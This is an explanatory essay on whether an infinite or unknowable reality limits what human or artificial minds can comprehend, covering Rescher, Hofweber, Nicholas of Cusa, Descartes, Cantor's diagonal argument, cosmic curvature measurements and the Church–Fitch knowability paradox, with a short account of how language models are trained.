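# Whether an infinite or unknowable reality limits what any intelligence, human or artificial, can comprehend

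## What does it mean to say that reality exceeds a mind?

Philosophers and scientists have long disagreed about whether there are parts of reality that humans cannot know or understand. Immanuel Kant held in the eighteenth century that people know things only as they appear, not as they are in themselves. In an 1872 lecture, the German physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond argued that science would never discover the ultimate nature of matter and mind. He summed this up in a Latin motto that became famous, *ignoramus et ignorabimus* ("we do not know and we shall not know"). David Hilbert rejected the motto for mathematics in 1900. The dispute now includes artificial intelligence, since engineers build systems that learn largely from human writing, and it is not obvious whether such systems inherit human limits, escape some of them or have others of their own.

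"Reality exceeds the mind" can mean several things, and an argument for one of them may not support the others. A person may not know a fact, may have no way of finding it out, or may be unable even to think it. She may also know the fact but have no idea why it is so.

### Four ways for a fact to escape a mind

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | A given knower, or everyone, does not in fact know it | What Julius Caesar ate for breakfast on the day of his murder |
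| Unknowable | A given knower, or anyone, could not come to know it | Whether the number of grains of sand on Earth on a certain day in 1923 was odd |
| Inconceivable | A given mind could not represent it in thought or language, even with unlimited time and memory | For a honeybee, that Greece has an economic crisis; for human beings, nobody can give one |
| Incomprehensible | A given mind cannot grasp why it is so and reason with it | Possibly, that anything exists at all |

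The breakfast example comes from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who uses it in *The Reach of Ignorance* (2009) to distinguish facts that nobody knows from facts that nobody can know. The answer to the breakfast question is lost, but evidence could in theory still turn up. Rescher takes the same view of yesterday's clouds, which vanished without a trace although somebody could have photographed them.

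Thomas Hofweber, in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?* (2016), considers it unknowable whether the number of grains of sand on Earth on 18 February 1923 was odd or even. Nobody counted them, but the fact is still very easy to think. Anyone can think that the number was odd, or that it was even, and can see that one of these thoughts must be true.

Hofweber's sand example looks less secure beside Rescher's clouds, though. If the clouds are knowable in principle because someone could have photographed them, then the number of grains should be too, because someone could have counted them, however absurd the labour. Rescher is not quite consistent on this. Later in the same chapter he lists the vanished dunes of past deserts among the things that natural processes conceal from people, because they leave no detectable trace in the present. The verdicts seem to differ because "could come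 to know" depends on the evidence available to the knower. An observer in 1923 with unlimited patience could perhaps have counted the grains, but nobody can recover the number from the evidence that survives today.

Hofweber calls the inconceivable "ineffable", a word he uses more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. When a person says that words cannot express how glad she is, words can still describe her gladness ("very, very glad"), even though they don't pass the feeling on. Hofweber is also asking only about thoughts, so it doesn't matter that a camera might record an event for which the photographer has no concept. He also sets aside truths that depend on a point of view. There may be a sense in which only one person, at one moment, can think exactly what he expresses by "I am hungry now", but that is because of who he is and when he thinks it, and has little to do with the power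 of human minds.

Calling something inconceivable may seem paradoxical, since doing so already seems to be a way of conceiving it. Hofweber accepts this worry for objects. An object about which nobody can say anything true looks incoherent, because that very description would be true of it. The worry doesn't extend to facts, because calling a fact inconceivable means that no sentence or thought of ours states it. People can still say true things about the fact, such as that they cannot state it.

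An inconceivable fact is also unknowable, on the usual assumption that a person can know only what she can represent. The sand example shows that an unknowable fact can still be conceivable. Comprehending a fact takes more than knowing it. Everybody knows that something exists, but Hofweber allows that why anything exists may be incomprehensible. In a more common case, a student knows a theorem without comprehending it because she has learned from a reliable textbook that it is true and understands what it states, but cannot follow the proof.

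It remains odd to argue for facts that nobody can know or think, when nobody can produce one. Rescher's reply rests on a point of logic. It is one thing to know that somebody is in the Library of Congress and another to know who is there. If K stands for "it is known that" and F for some property, the two claims are

K(∃x)Fx and (∃x)KFx.

The first is knowing that something or other has F, and the second is knowing of a particular thing that it has F. Rescher's example is a speed limit. Nobody doubts that it saves lives, but no one can identify the people who would otherwise have died. He argues that knowledge of one's own ignorance has to be of the first, general kind, because to identify a particular fact *as* a fact is already to claim to know it. Hofweber makes a similar point about inconceivable facts, arguing that general arguments can give good reason to believe in them without an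 example. It is therefore unfair to demand one. But the case for such facts then rests entirely on the general argument, and no example can make up for a weak premise.

### Limits in principle and in practice

Hofweber's second example with sand is the full list of distances between every pair of grains on Earth. With about 10²⁴ grains, there are roughly 5 × 10⁴⁷ distances, and stating one per second would take more than 10⁴⁰ years. No human being will ever state or think the whole list, because we lack the time and memory. But each entry is an ordinary fact about two grains, and the whole list is just these facts joined by "and".

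More time, memory and energy would remove a limit in practice, but not a limit in principle. Hofweber admits that the boundary between the two is not completely clear, and that "can" has several readings, each of which gives a different notion of the inconceivable. To find the interesting one, he holds a mind's basic make-up fixed and lets its circumstances vary. Suppose that people can think about a particular object only if a chain of causes links them to it. Then they cannot think about individual objects so far away that no signal has reached them. Hofweber does not treat this as a shortcoming of the human mind, because a person closer to those objects would need no new mental powers to think about them.

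He offers a test for the harder cases, in which an alien grasps some fact and has also mastered a human language. If the alien could communicate the fact to people, then they were only badly placed or badly informed. If it could never do so, the limit lies in the human mind.

Rescher observes that Caesar could not have known that his sword contained tungsten, because the concept of tungsten did not yet exist, not because he lacked brain power. More time to think, with the ideas of his own day, might not have helped him. But a patient modern chemist could presumably have taught him the concept. So by Hofweber's test, tungsten was unavailable to a Roman of the first century BC but not inconceivable for a mind like Caesar's, which would be a stronger claim.

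A knower can also lack information, but a review of *Ignorance*, the book in which Rescher's chapter appears, describes his main subject as ignorance that no amount of new information could dispel. Some of his cases depend on how nature works, such as the moment at which an unstable atom will decay. In others, the claim to know would contradict itself. Nobody can truthfully say, "This is a fact, and I do not know it", because calling it a fact means claiming to know it.

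### A limit for whom?

A limit on comprehension is always relative to a particular mind or group of minds. Lacking the concept of tungsten limited what Caesar and his contemporaries could think, until their descendants acquired it. No honeybee can understand an economic crisis in Greece, though most newspaper readers can. Hofweber asks only what human beings can represent, and leaves open whether other creatures could think what people cannot.

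Some limits would apply to more than one species. If atomic decay is truly random, as Rescher assumes, then no physical instrument or computer, however well designed, can predict when an atom will decay. A few facts also seem unknowable to anyone. If nobody ever thinks or says anything about an object, that is a fact about the object, but anyone who thought it would make it false. Hofweber, who discusses this case, does not count the fact as inconceivable, because the thought makes sense. But nobody can have the thought while it is true, so nobody can know it.

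Arguments about the limits of "the mind" often start from a premise about one of these groups and draw a conclusion about another. A premise about how human brains evolved can support a conclusion about human beings, and perhaps about other animals with a similar history, but it gives no direct reason to expect the same limit in a machine. A premise about logic alone would apply equally to people and machines. A premise about physics applies to anything that obeys the physics, including every computer.

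### Haldane's remark

In 1927 the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane wrote that he suspected the universe was "not only queerer than we suppose, but queerer than we can suppose". People still use the sentence to sum up the idea that reality exceeds the mind, but the word "can" is ambiguous. Haldane may have meant that the universe is stranger than anyone could suppose with the science of the day, which is close to a commonplace. Or he may have meant that it is stranger than human beings could *ever* suppose, whatever they discovered, which is a claim about a limit in principle.

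The physicist David Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, thinks that the early writers who used such phrases rarely explained them and often seemed to have the weaker meaning in mind. As evidence, he cites Haldane's prediction, in the same essay, that humans will eventually see the world as other kinds of mind see it. That prediction seems to rule out a permanent barrier.

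The evidence is good but not decisive. Just after the famous sentence, Haldane adds that there may be more things in heaven and earth than *any* philosophy can dream of, which sounds like the stronger claim. He also invents a philosophical barnacle that believes only in what its arms can touch, and he judges human beings to be only a little freer, because evolution has confined their thinking to what helped their ancestors survive. Yet he thinks that physicists and biologists have begun to think in new ways. Perhaps Haldane never chose between the two meanings. He sometimes uses "we" for people with their present habits of thought and sometimes for whatever people may become. Wolpert asks the stronger question of whether human beings, with all the tools they add to their brains, must always be unable to conceive of some of reality.

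### Five arguments

Five arguments for such limits recur in the literature.

- From infinity: reality contains infinitely many facts, and a finite mind can hold only finitely many of them.
- From unknowable truths: some truths have a form that prevents anyone from learning them, because they would no longer be true if somebody did.
- From unknown unknowns: people are ignorant of some things without being aware that there is a question to ask, and so they cannot tell how much they are missing.
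- From proof and computation: any consistent system of axioms and rules that a program can check, and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, leaves some statements undecidable (neither provable nor refutable in it), and some classes of question defeat every possible program in at least some cases.
- From missing concepts: a mind that evolved to find food and avoid danger probably lacks concepts that parts of reality require.

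These arguments do not all have the same conclusion. The argument from missing concepts is directly about what a mind cannot conceive. The argument from proof does not by itself show that anything is inconceivable, because a mathematician can write down an undecidable statement and understand every symbol in it.

### What a language model is

Much of the discussion of machine minds concerns language models, AI systems that developers train to predict text. Given the opening of a passage, a model assigns probabilities to what might come next, and training adjusts it so that the actual continuation becomes more probable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, explains how these models work. Each is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength, or "weights". When the model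 makes a mistake in training, an algorithm changes the weights to improve its performance. The network develops its own internal representations of patterns in the data without anyone writing them in by hand. These range from simple features in the early layers to more abstract ones in deeper layers.

The first and largest stage is pre-training. Developers gather examples from across the internet, filter them, and train the model on billions or trillions of them over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. For a language model, the examples are mostly text that people wrote, though many current systems also learn from pictures and sound. Developers then refine the model in a second stage, post-training. They may use narrower datasets, such as radiological images, and increasingly they use synthetic data, which algorithms or simulations generate. They may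 also train a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. Models therefore no longer learn only from what people have recorded, even if human work lies behind most of the data.

Post-training usually includes reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the system according to a score for its outputs. Developers have also used this general kind of training to make models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits such "reasoning systems" with marked gains in mathematics, coding and science. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score reflects which outputs people prefer, so human judgement sets the standard. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers use for tasks such as mathematics and programming, the score depends on whether the answer is correct. A computer can often check this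 by running the code or comparing a final number, and the model can earn the reward by a method that no person showed it.

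## Does an infinite reality defeat a finite mind?

The argument from infinity has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Reality contains infinitely many facts.
2. A mind can hold only finitely many of them.
3. A finite amount is nothing, or almost nothing, beside an infinite one.
4. So a mind grasps nothing, or almost nothing, of reality.

To "hold" a fact can mean either to have stored it as a separate item or to be able to work it out when needed. The conclusion that a finite mind grasps "nothing" of reality is also much stronger than the conclusion that it grasps "almost nothing". If people grasped nothing of reality, there would be no science, but someone who grasps a tiny share might still have the share that explains the rest.

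### The polygon and the circle

In 1440 the German churchman and philosopher Nicholas of Cusa gave a classic version of the argument in *On Learned Ignorance*, which Jasper Hopkins translated into English in 1981. He argues that people judge what is uncertain by comparing it with something they take to be certain, as a geometer traces a theorem back to first principles. The more steps the comparison needs, the harder it is. But Cusa thinks nothing finite stands in any proportion to the infinite, so no chain of comparisons could reach it. He concludes that the infinite, as such, is unknown.

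The infinite he means is God, but he extends the point to the truth about anything. He holds that truth, like being a circle, does not come in degrees. He compares the mind to a polygon and truth to the circle around it. Adding angles makes the polygon more like the circle, but it never becomes one.

The comparison is easy to work out in numbers. If the circle has radius 1, its area is π, and a regular polygon with *n* sides inside it has the area

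(*n*/2) × sin(360°/*n*).

A hexagon inscribed in a circle misses about 17% of the circle's area. A polygon with 12 sides misses about 4.5%, and one with 96 sides misses about 0.07%. Each doubling of the sides cuts the gap to roughly a quarter, and 2,566 sides bring it below one part in a million, although the polygon still lacks infinitely many sides at every stage.

Adding sides to the polygon never brings it any closer to having infinitely many, but it can bring the polygon's area as close to the circle's as anyone likes. Cusa's image therefore supports the claim that a finite mind never has the *exact* truth, but not the claim that it has almost none of the truth. Cusa himself says that people come closer to the truth as they learn more about their ignorance, which would make little sense if every mind stayed equally far away.

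The polygon analogy has a further difficulty, because a geometer can prove that no polygon equals the circle only if she already understands the circle. She can define it in one line, as all the points at distance 1 from a centre, and derive its exact area. People therefore have better ways to represent a circle than polygons. Cusa could answer that he meant the polygon only as an illustration, and he does ask his readers to look beyond the literal sense of his examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Cusanus also stresses how much his philosophy relies on flexible metaphors. But if the polygon is only an illustration, his argument depends on the premise that the infinite escapes all comparison.

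### Touching a mountain

René Descartes agreed that a finite mind cannot grasp the infinite, but he thought it could still know something about it. In a letter to his friend Marin Mersenne dated 15 April 1630 (in *Selected Correspondence of Descartes*, 2013), he writes that people know God's greatness even though they cannot grasp it. He compares God to a king who seems more majestic when his subjects know him less well, as long as they know enough to be sure they have a king. By contrast, he thinks people can grasp every mathematical truth by concentrating on it, because God has placed these truths in human minds.

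Descartes used a better comparison in a letter the following month. A person can touch a mountain with her hands, but she cannot put her arms around it as she could around a tree. Similarly, he says, we can know something just by touching it with our thought, but to comprehend it we must embrace it.

Descartes uses "comprehend" in a more demanding sense than the ordinary one. A geologist can explain how a mountain rose and predict how it will erode without having examined every stone. She has not embraced the mountain in Descartes's sense, but she understands why it is there. A finite mind cannot comprehend an infinite thing if comprehending means taking in the whole, but this does not follow if it means understanding why something is so.

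In the April letter Descartes also discussed a puzzle Mersenne had raised. An infinitely long line would contain infinitely many feet and infinitely many fathoms, and since a fathom is six feet, the first infinity would be six times the second. Mersenne thought that one infinity could not be bigger than another. Descartes asked why not, but then wondered what basis anyone has for judging this, since an infinity that people could grasp would no longer be infinite.

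In the late nineteenth century, Georg Cantor supplied a basis for comparing infinite collections. He defined two collections as the same size if their members pair off with none left over on either side. An endless line therefore contains exactly as many fathoms as feet, because the first foot pairs with the first fathom, the second with the second, and so on. Cantor also proved that some infinite collections are larger than others. These results count against Cusa's premise. Cusa believed that if number were infinite, all order and distinction among numbers would cease, yet Cantor used proofs that fit on a page to compare infinite collections. Cusa could still insist that God is not a collection of any size, but then his argument is about God, and it doesn't follow that a world with infinitely many facts is beyond understanding.

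### Is the physical universe infinite?

Nobody knows whether space is infinite, but people who find the argument persuasive often have the night sky in mind and assume that it is.

Astronomers can measure the curvature of space. The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees in flat space, more in "closed" space, which curves like the surface of a ball, and less in "open" space, which curves like a saddle. Cosmologists write the curvature as Ω_K, which is zero for flat space, negative for closed space and positive for open space.

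One source of evidence is the cosmic microwave background, the oldest detectable light. Another is the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which traces the expansion of space by measuring how galaxies cluster at different distances. *SPT-3G D1* (2025) combines maps of the background radiation from three experiments, with and without DESI data. Forero-Sánchez, Novell-Masot and colleagues (2026), in *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO*, add finer statistics of the clustering. Turner, Dhawan and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe*, leave out the background radiation and compare DESI's distances with distances measured from exploding stars.

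| Analysis | Data | Ω_K |
|---|---|---|
| *SPT-3G D1* | Background radiation | −0.0085 ± 0.0048 |
| *SPT-3G D1* | Background radiation and DESI | 0.0027 ± 0.0012 |
| Forero-Sánchez and colleagues | DESI | 0.022 ± 0.025 |
| Forero-Sánchez and colleagues | Background radiation and DESI | 0.0027 ± 0.0012 |
| Turner and colleagues | Exploding stars and DESI | 0.22 to 0.33, depending on the sample, each ± 0.10 to 0.15 |

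The sign of the measured curvature depends on the data. The background radiation alone leans towards a closed universe, but adding DESI shifts the result towards an open one. Most of these results lie about two standard deviations from zero, a gap that chance alone would produce roughly one time in twenty. They also depend on the method. An earlier DESI analysis, *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026), found a preference for an open universe that weakened with a different statistical treatment of the background radiation and disappeared when the analysis allowed dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, to change over time. *Reanalyzing DESI DR1* (2025) reports that DESI brings the combined result closer to flat. Turner and colleagues call their hints of an open universe "not conclusive", and the curvature measured from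 one of their three samples changed sign when they used only its more distant stars.

Even a precise measurement of curvature would not settle whether space is infinite. *The Topology of the Universe* (Copi, Mihaylov and colleagues, 2026) describes the idea that flat or open space must go on for ever as a long-standing misconception. Curvature is a local property, and a space can be flat everywhere and still finite if it joins up with itself. The simplest case is a box in which anything that leaves through one face comes back in through the opposite face. A traveller in such a universe never meets an edge, but if she keeps going straight she returns to where she started. The paper illustrates this with a universe containing a single cactus. An observer there would see endless rows of cacti, because light from the one plant reaches her after crossing the universe once, twice or any number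 of times.

Astronomers can look for signs of repeating space in the background radiation, which comes from a sphere around the observer. If space repeats itself over a distance shorter than the sphere's diameter, the sphere overlaps with its own copy, and the same pattern of warm and cold spots should appear around two different circles in the sky. Researchers once thought they had found such a pair, but it was a software error. Because they have found none, they infer that the shortest loop around the universe that starts and ends at Earth is at least about 98.5% of the sphere's diameter. This limit applies only to loops through our position. Copi and colleagues note that in some of the possible spaces, an observer elsewhere could have a loop six times shorter.

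A pair of matching circles would be strong evidence that space is finite in at least one direction. But no search could establish that space is infinite, because it might repeat itself just beyond the distance searched. Measurement also cannot show that the curvature is exactly zero. If Ω_K were −0.0001, space would be closed and finite, with a radius of curvature about thirty times the distance to the edge of the visible universe, but no present instrument could tell it from flat space. Whether the universe is infinite is currently unknown, and if it is infinite, observation alone may never establish it.

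### What the horizons hide

If the universe were finite but very large, we would still be unable to see most of it. Light has had about 13.8 billion years to travel since the Big Bang, and space has expanded during that time, so the most distant matter whose light could have reached us is now about 46 billion light-years away. There may be a great deal beyond that distance, but no signal from there has had time to reach us.

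This boundary is different from the distance beyond which galaxies recede faster than light, though people often confuse the two. Tamara Davis and Charles Lineweaver show in *Expanding Confusion* that such misunderstandings are common, even in textbooks. Astronomers can see galaxies that have always receded faster than light. Their light at first loses ground to the expansion, but it later enters regions that recede slower than light, and from there it can reach us.

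Waiting will bring more of the universe into view, but perhaps not all of it. If dark energy keeps its present strength, light that leaves today from a galaxy more than about 17 billion light-years away will never reach the Earth. That would be a limit in principle for anyone who stays here. But dark energy may not keep its strength. Forero-Sánchez and colleagues found that data from DESI and the background radiation together favour a changing dark energy by 2.8 standard deviations, though data from DESI and exploding stars alone gave only 1.6. If the universe's expansion stopped accelerating for good, the light might eventually arrive, and the limit would be one of time.

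Every observer, human or not, has her own horizons. Someone 60 billion light-years away could see things that we cannot, and vice versa, so facts about those things are not inconceivable by Hofweber's standard. The horizons hide particular events and objects, but they don't prevent anyone from working out the laws of nature from what lies inside. We can only assume that the same laws hold outside, because nobody can go and check.

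### More facts than sentences

The argument from infinity does not depend on astronomy, because arithmetic alone supplies infinitely many facts: 1 is less than 2, 2 is less than 3, and so on. A stronger version rests on the claim that there are more facts than any language has sentences.

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz worked on this idea from the 1690s. He reasoned that a finite alphabet allows only finitely many books of any given length, so a human race that lasted long enough would eventually have to repeat what it had already written. But he believed that every piece of matter contains endless detail, which no book could exhaust. In *How Much Can Be Known?* (2006), Rescher develops this into an argument that the infinity of facts is larger than the infinity of statements, because all statements could be put in an infinite list but facts are too numerous for any list.

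An easy way to list the statements is to write out all the one-letter strings in alphabetical order, then all the two-letter strings, and so on. Most of these strings are gibberish, but every English sentence appears after finitely many steps. A reader with unlimited time would eventually reach any given sentence, even though she would never finish the list.

The real numbers, which include every endless decimal, cannot form such a list. Cantor showed this with a method that logicians call diagonalisation. Suppose that somebody claims to have listed all the real numbers between 0 and 1, and that the list begins like this:

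| Place on the list | Number |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.**5**183… |
| 2 | 0.3**3**33… |
| 3 | 0.14**1**5… |
| 4 | 0.718**2**… |

The digits on the diagonal are 5, 3, 1 and 2. We can build a new number by writing 4 wherever the diagonal has a 5, and 5 wherever it has anything else. The new number begins 0.4555…. It differs from the first number in the first decimal place, from the second in the second, and so on, so it is not on the list. Adding it at the top does not help, because the same steps then produce another missing number. The argument works for any list, so no list is complete. Alan Turing later used the same method to find limits on what computer programs can do.

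There is at least one fact about every real number, such as whether it is greater than one half. If there are more real numbers than sentences, there are also more facts than sentences, so some facts have no sentence that states them. Unlimited time and memory would not help, because even an immortal who wrote for ever would produce only a list of sentences, and no list can include a separate entry for every real number.

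But some of the facts that no sentence states are dull, such as the fact that a certain endless decimal is greater than one half. That fact follows from a definition of "greater" that a child can learn, and a mind that lacks a name for the decimal still understands what it is for a number to exceed one half. Other unstated facts may be stranger, but the counting argument gives no reason to think so. Nor does it show that the *physical* world contains so many facts, unless space or some other quantity is continuous, which physicists have not settled.

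### Could every number have a description?

The logicians Joel David Hamkins, David Linetsky and Jonas Reitz raised a more technical objection in *Pointwise Definable Models of Set Theory* (2013). They point out a gap in an argument that mathematicians often repeat, which is that some real numbers have no definition because every definition is a finite string of symbols and there are more real numbers than such strings.

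The gap concerns the list that pairs each definition with the number it defines. Cantor's proof shows that no list within a mathematical universe contains all of that universe's real numbers, but it does not apply to a pairing that exists only from outside that universe. Alfred Tarski proved that the language of set theory cannot define truth for all of its own sentences, so nobody working inside the theory can in general construct the pairing. Hamkins, Linetsky and Reitz prove that if the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, they have models in which every object, and so every real number, has a definition of its own. Such a model still contains no list of all its real numbers, because that list exists only outside the model.

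The result shows only that counting cannot prove that some real numbers lack definitions. It leaves open whether every real number has one. The counting argument still works for languages weak enough to describe from outside. For instance, set theory can describe which number each computer program prints, so there are numbers whose digits no program could print. Set theory can also define one of these numbers with a diagonal argument, so a number beyond the reach of a weaker language can be defined in a richer one.

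Write *L* for a precisely specified language of this kind and *f* for a fact. It is easy to confuse two claims:

(∀*L*)(∃*f*) *L* cannot state *f*, and (∃*f*)(∀*L*) *L* cannot state *f*.

The diagonal method supports the claim that every such language misses something, since it turns any complete list of a language's definitions into a number that the language leaves out. It doesn't follow that there is one thing that every language misses, which somebody would need to establish to show that a fact lies permanently beyond words.

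Ordinary language leaves another loophole, because the same sentence can state different facts on different occasions. "The table is *this* long", said with hands held apart, may refer to any length in a continuous range. So there may be more facts that people could state than there are sentences, even though people will only ever state a finite number of them.

### No set of all truths

All these arguments compare the facts a mind can hold with the total. The American philosopher Patrick Grim argued in the 1980s that there is no total, in the sense that there is no set of all truths. A set is any collection that counts as a single object with definite members.

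His proof starts by supposing that such a set, *T*, exists. For every selection of members from *T*, there is a separate truth, for instance that "snow is white" is, or is not, in that selection. So there are at least as many truths as selections. But Cantor proved that any set, even an infinite one, has more selections than members. A set of three truths, for example, has eight selections, counting those that include none or all of them. So there would be more truths than *T* contains, which contradicts the assumption that *T* contains every truth.

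The step that covers infinite sets uses the diagonal method again. Joshua Spencer tells it as a story in *All Things Must Pass Away*. Suppose every plurality of things (any one or more of them) were paired with a different individual. An individual is "sinful" if it is not among the things it is paired with, and all the sinful individuals together are The Fallen. The Fallen must also be paired with an individual, named Eve. If Eve is among The Fallen, she is sinful, so she is not among the things she is paired with, which are The Fallen. If she is not among The Fallen, she is not among the things she is paired with, so she is sinful and must be among The Fallen. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no such pairing exists.

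Spencer puts the argument in terms of "things" rather than sets to answer the objection that there are such things as *all the truths*, even if they are too many to form a set. He thinks this objection fails if, for any things, there is a further thing that corresponds to just those things, such as the proposition that they exist. A critic can reject that premise. Some philosophers count two propositions as one whenever they are true in exactly the same possible circumstances. On their view, all necessary truths are a single truth, so Grim's many extra truths about what belongs to which selection may be just one.

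In an exchange published in 1993, Alvin Plantinga and Grim debated whether anyone, including God, could be omniscient if there is no set of all truths. Plantinga argued that omniscience does not require such a set, only that God know every true proposition. He added that if it were impossible to talk about all propositions, Grim's own conclusion would face the same problem, since it appears to be a claim about all of them.

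Spencer gives an example that helps Plantinga here, although he uses it to defend his own view. Suppose we could speak of only finitely many whole numbers at a time. Then no numbers would be *all* the numbers, because any finite group leaves some out. But every number would still be either 1 or 2 or 3 and so on. A claim about every case can therefore be true of each case individually, without anyone first collecting the cases.

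If Plantinga is right, Grim's proof does not show that any particular truth is beyond a mind's grasp. The proof even raises a problem for the argument from infinity. Saying that people grasp almost nothing of reality means comparing what they know with everything there is to know. If the truths never form a completed total, it is unclear what their knowledge is being compared with.

### How a few axioms cover infinitely many cases

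A mind can hold only finitely many facts if each is stored as a separate record. A brain has finitely many cells and a computer finitely many circuits, and notebooks and disks add only finitely more storage. But much of what people know is general, and a general statement covers cases that nobody has ever considered.

Take the sum of the first *n* whole numbers, which is

1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

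The sum of the first *n* positive whole numbers is *n*(*n* + 1)/2. The formula is right for *n* = 1, since both sides equal 1. If it is right for some number *n*, it is also right for the next, because adding *n* + 1 to *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/2. These two steps prove infinitely many facts, one for each positive whole number. Someone who follows them knows that the first million numbers add up to 500,000,500,000 without adding them, and also understands why. The physicist David Deutsch argues for unlimited progress on the grounds that good explanations apply beyond the cases that first prompted them.

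This works because the sums have a pattern. Mathematicians can say precisely how unusual that is by using compression, which means describing data with something shorter from which the data can be recovered. For example, the instruction "write 01 half a million times" exactly reproduces a string of a million binary digits, or bits, that alternates between 0 and 1. But if the string records a million tosses of a fair coin, there is almost certainly no description much shorter than the string itself.

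There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits. A description that shortens one of them by more than 20 bits can have at most *n* − 21 bits, and there are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ descriptions that short. Each description can stand for only one string, so fewer than 1 in 2²⁰ strings, or less than one in a million, can be shortened by that much. This holds for any compression method fixed in advance, however intelligent the mind using it. If the facts of the world were like a typical string, nobody could state them much more briefly than by listing them.

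They are not all like that, at least in the part of the world that people have studied. Hofweber's list of some 5 × 10⁴⁷ distances between grains of sand is an example. Anyone who had three coordinates for each grain, or 3 × 10²⁴ numbers in all, could calculate every distance with Pythagoras's theorem. The list of coordinates is still hopelessly long, but it is more than 10²³ times shorter than the list of distances. This works because geometry makes the distances depend on one another. The coordinates probably have no such pattern, since wind and water scattered the grains more or less haphazardly.

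Cosmology has a similar division between regularities and accidents. DESI has recorded more than 14 million usable galaxies and quasars. Forero-Sánchez and colleagues reduce their clustering to a handful of quantities for each range of distance, such as how strongly matter clumps and how fast the clumps grow, and then fit these with a model that has only a few adjustable numbers. This summary captures the regular part of the data and leaves out the accidents. It is not compression in the strict sense, because nobody could recover the position of a single galaxy from it. A cosmologist may understand very well why galaxies tend to cluster without knowing why a particular galaxy is exactly where observations show it to be.

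The argument from infinity shows that no mind, whether brain or machine, can list every fact. If reality contains infinitely many facts that no pattern connects, a mind must always leave out infinitely many that it could not have worked out. But the argument doesn't show that a finite mind cannot understand the laws that the facts obey. That would require a further premise, such as that there are infinitely many laws and no finite number of them explains the rest. The size of reality doesn't support this premise, because an infinite universe could follow a few short laws and a small one could follow none. The success of physics is some evidence against it, though weaker than it seems, because scientists have made most progress where the patterns were short enough to find.

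## Are there truths that nobody could ever know?

The argument from infinity has little force against a mind that could hold infinitely many facts. But in 1945 the American logician Alonzo Church wrote a short proof that if there is at least one truth that nobody ever knows, then there are some truths that even such a mind could not know. The proof has no premise about brains, memory or the size of the universe.

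### The uncounted oats

Suppose that a man called Julian has muesli for breakfast. His bowl holds a definite number of oats, but he doesn't count them, and he eats the evidence, so nobody will ever know the number. The example comes from Schlöder (2019), in *Counterfactual knowability revisited*. If there were in fact 1,217 oats, this statement is true:

Julian ate 1,217 oats, and nobody ever knows that he ate 1,217 oats.

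Anyone who knew the whole statement would know that Julian ate 1,217 oats. That would make the second half of the statement false, and nobody can know something false. So nobody could know the statement, even though it is true.

Let *p* be "Julian ate 1,217 oats" and let K*p* mean that someone, at some time, knows that *p*. ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", □ means "necessarily" and ◇ means "possibly". The six-line proof here is the version in Bjerring (2011), *Review of Joe Salerno's (ed) New Essays on the Knowability Paradox*.

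| Line | In symbols | In words | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K(*p* ∧ ¬K*p*) | Someone knows that *p* is true and that nobody ever knows it | Assumed, to see what follows |
| 2 | K*p* ∧ K¬K*p* | Someone knows *p*, and someone knows that nobody ever knows *p* | Whoever knows "A and B" knows A and knows B |
| 3 | K*p* ∧ ¬K*p* | Someone knows *p*, and nobody ever knows *p* | Whatever anyone knows is true |
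| 4 | ¬K(*p* ∧ ¬K*p*) | Nobody knows the statement in line 1 | The assumption led to a contradiction |
| 5 | □¬K(*p* ∧ ¬K*p*) | Necessarily, nobody knows it | Whatever logic proves without further assumptions is necessary |
| 6 | ¬◇K(*p* ∧ ¬K*p*) | Nobody could know it | "Necessarily not" means "not possibly" |

The result conflicts with the knowability principle, the thesis that every truth could be known by someone at some time, or ∀*p*(*p* → ◇K*p*). Anyone who keeps the principle has to deny that there are truths of the form *p* ∧ ¬K*p*. In ordinary logic, that means accepting that every truth, including the number of oats in every bowl of muesli, is known by someone at some time, or ∀*p*(*p* → K*p*).

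K already covers anything that will ever be known, so waiting for future discoveries doesn't help. As Schlöder points out, all sentient life could end tomorrow, long before anyone had discovered everything.

### From a referee's report to a theorem

Church wrote the proof as an anonymous referee of a paper by Frederic Fitch, a logician at Yale. Fitch wanted to define value in terms of what people would want if they were better informed. Roughly, a thing is valuable to a person if there is some truth such that, if she knew it, she would desire the thing. But if she cannot know that truth, the condition is impossible. Many logicians count every conditional with an impossible condition as true, and the definition would then make everything valuable to everyone.

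Joe Salerno's catalogue of the surviving documents, *Fitch, Church and Nagel Papers* (2006), dates Church's handwritten report to January or February 1945. Church sent it to Ernest Nagel, an editor of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. Fitch replied, Church wrote a second, more formal report, and by 13 April Fitch had withdrawn the paper because of a defect in his definition. He returned to the subject in a lecture in December 1961 and published the result in 1963 as one theorem among several, crediting the unnamed referee. *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002), Berit Brogaard and Salerno's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that the referee's identity became known only in 2005. Fitch apparently saw nothing paradoxical in the theorem. It became famous in the 1970s, when W. D. Hart and Colin McGinn rediscovered it and philosophers began to use it against the view that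 every truth is verifiable.

Church did not think the proof was valid. His objection to line 2, which *Church's Solution to the Knowability Paradox* (2006) quotes, is that no law of psychology forces people to believe the consequences of their beliefs, and "it is an empirical fact that there are fools". A great enough fool might believe "A and B" without believing either A or B. The British philosopher Timothy Williamson adds that a sensible person might die or lose her train of thought before drawing the inference.

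Williamson also found a version that doesn't need line 2. It replaces the statement about the oats with "Julian ate 1,217 oats, and nobody ever knows any statement that joins this to something else with 'and'". Anyone who knew the new statement would know a statement of that kind, so the new statement would be false. This version assumes only that whatever people know is true, and that some truth is never known, even as part of a longer one.

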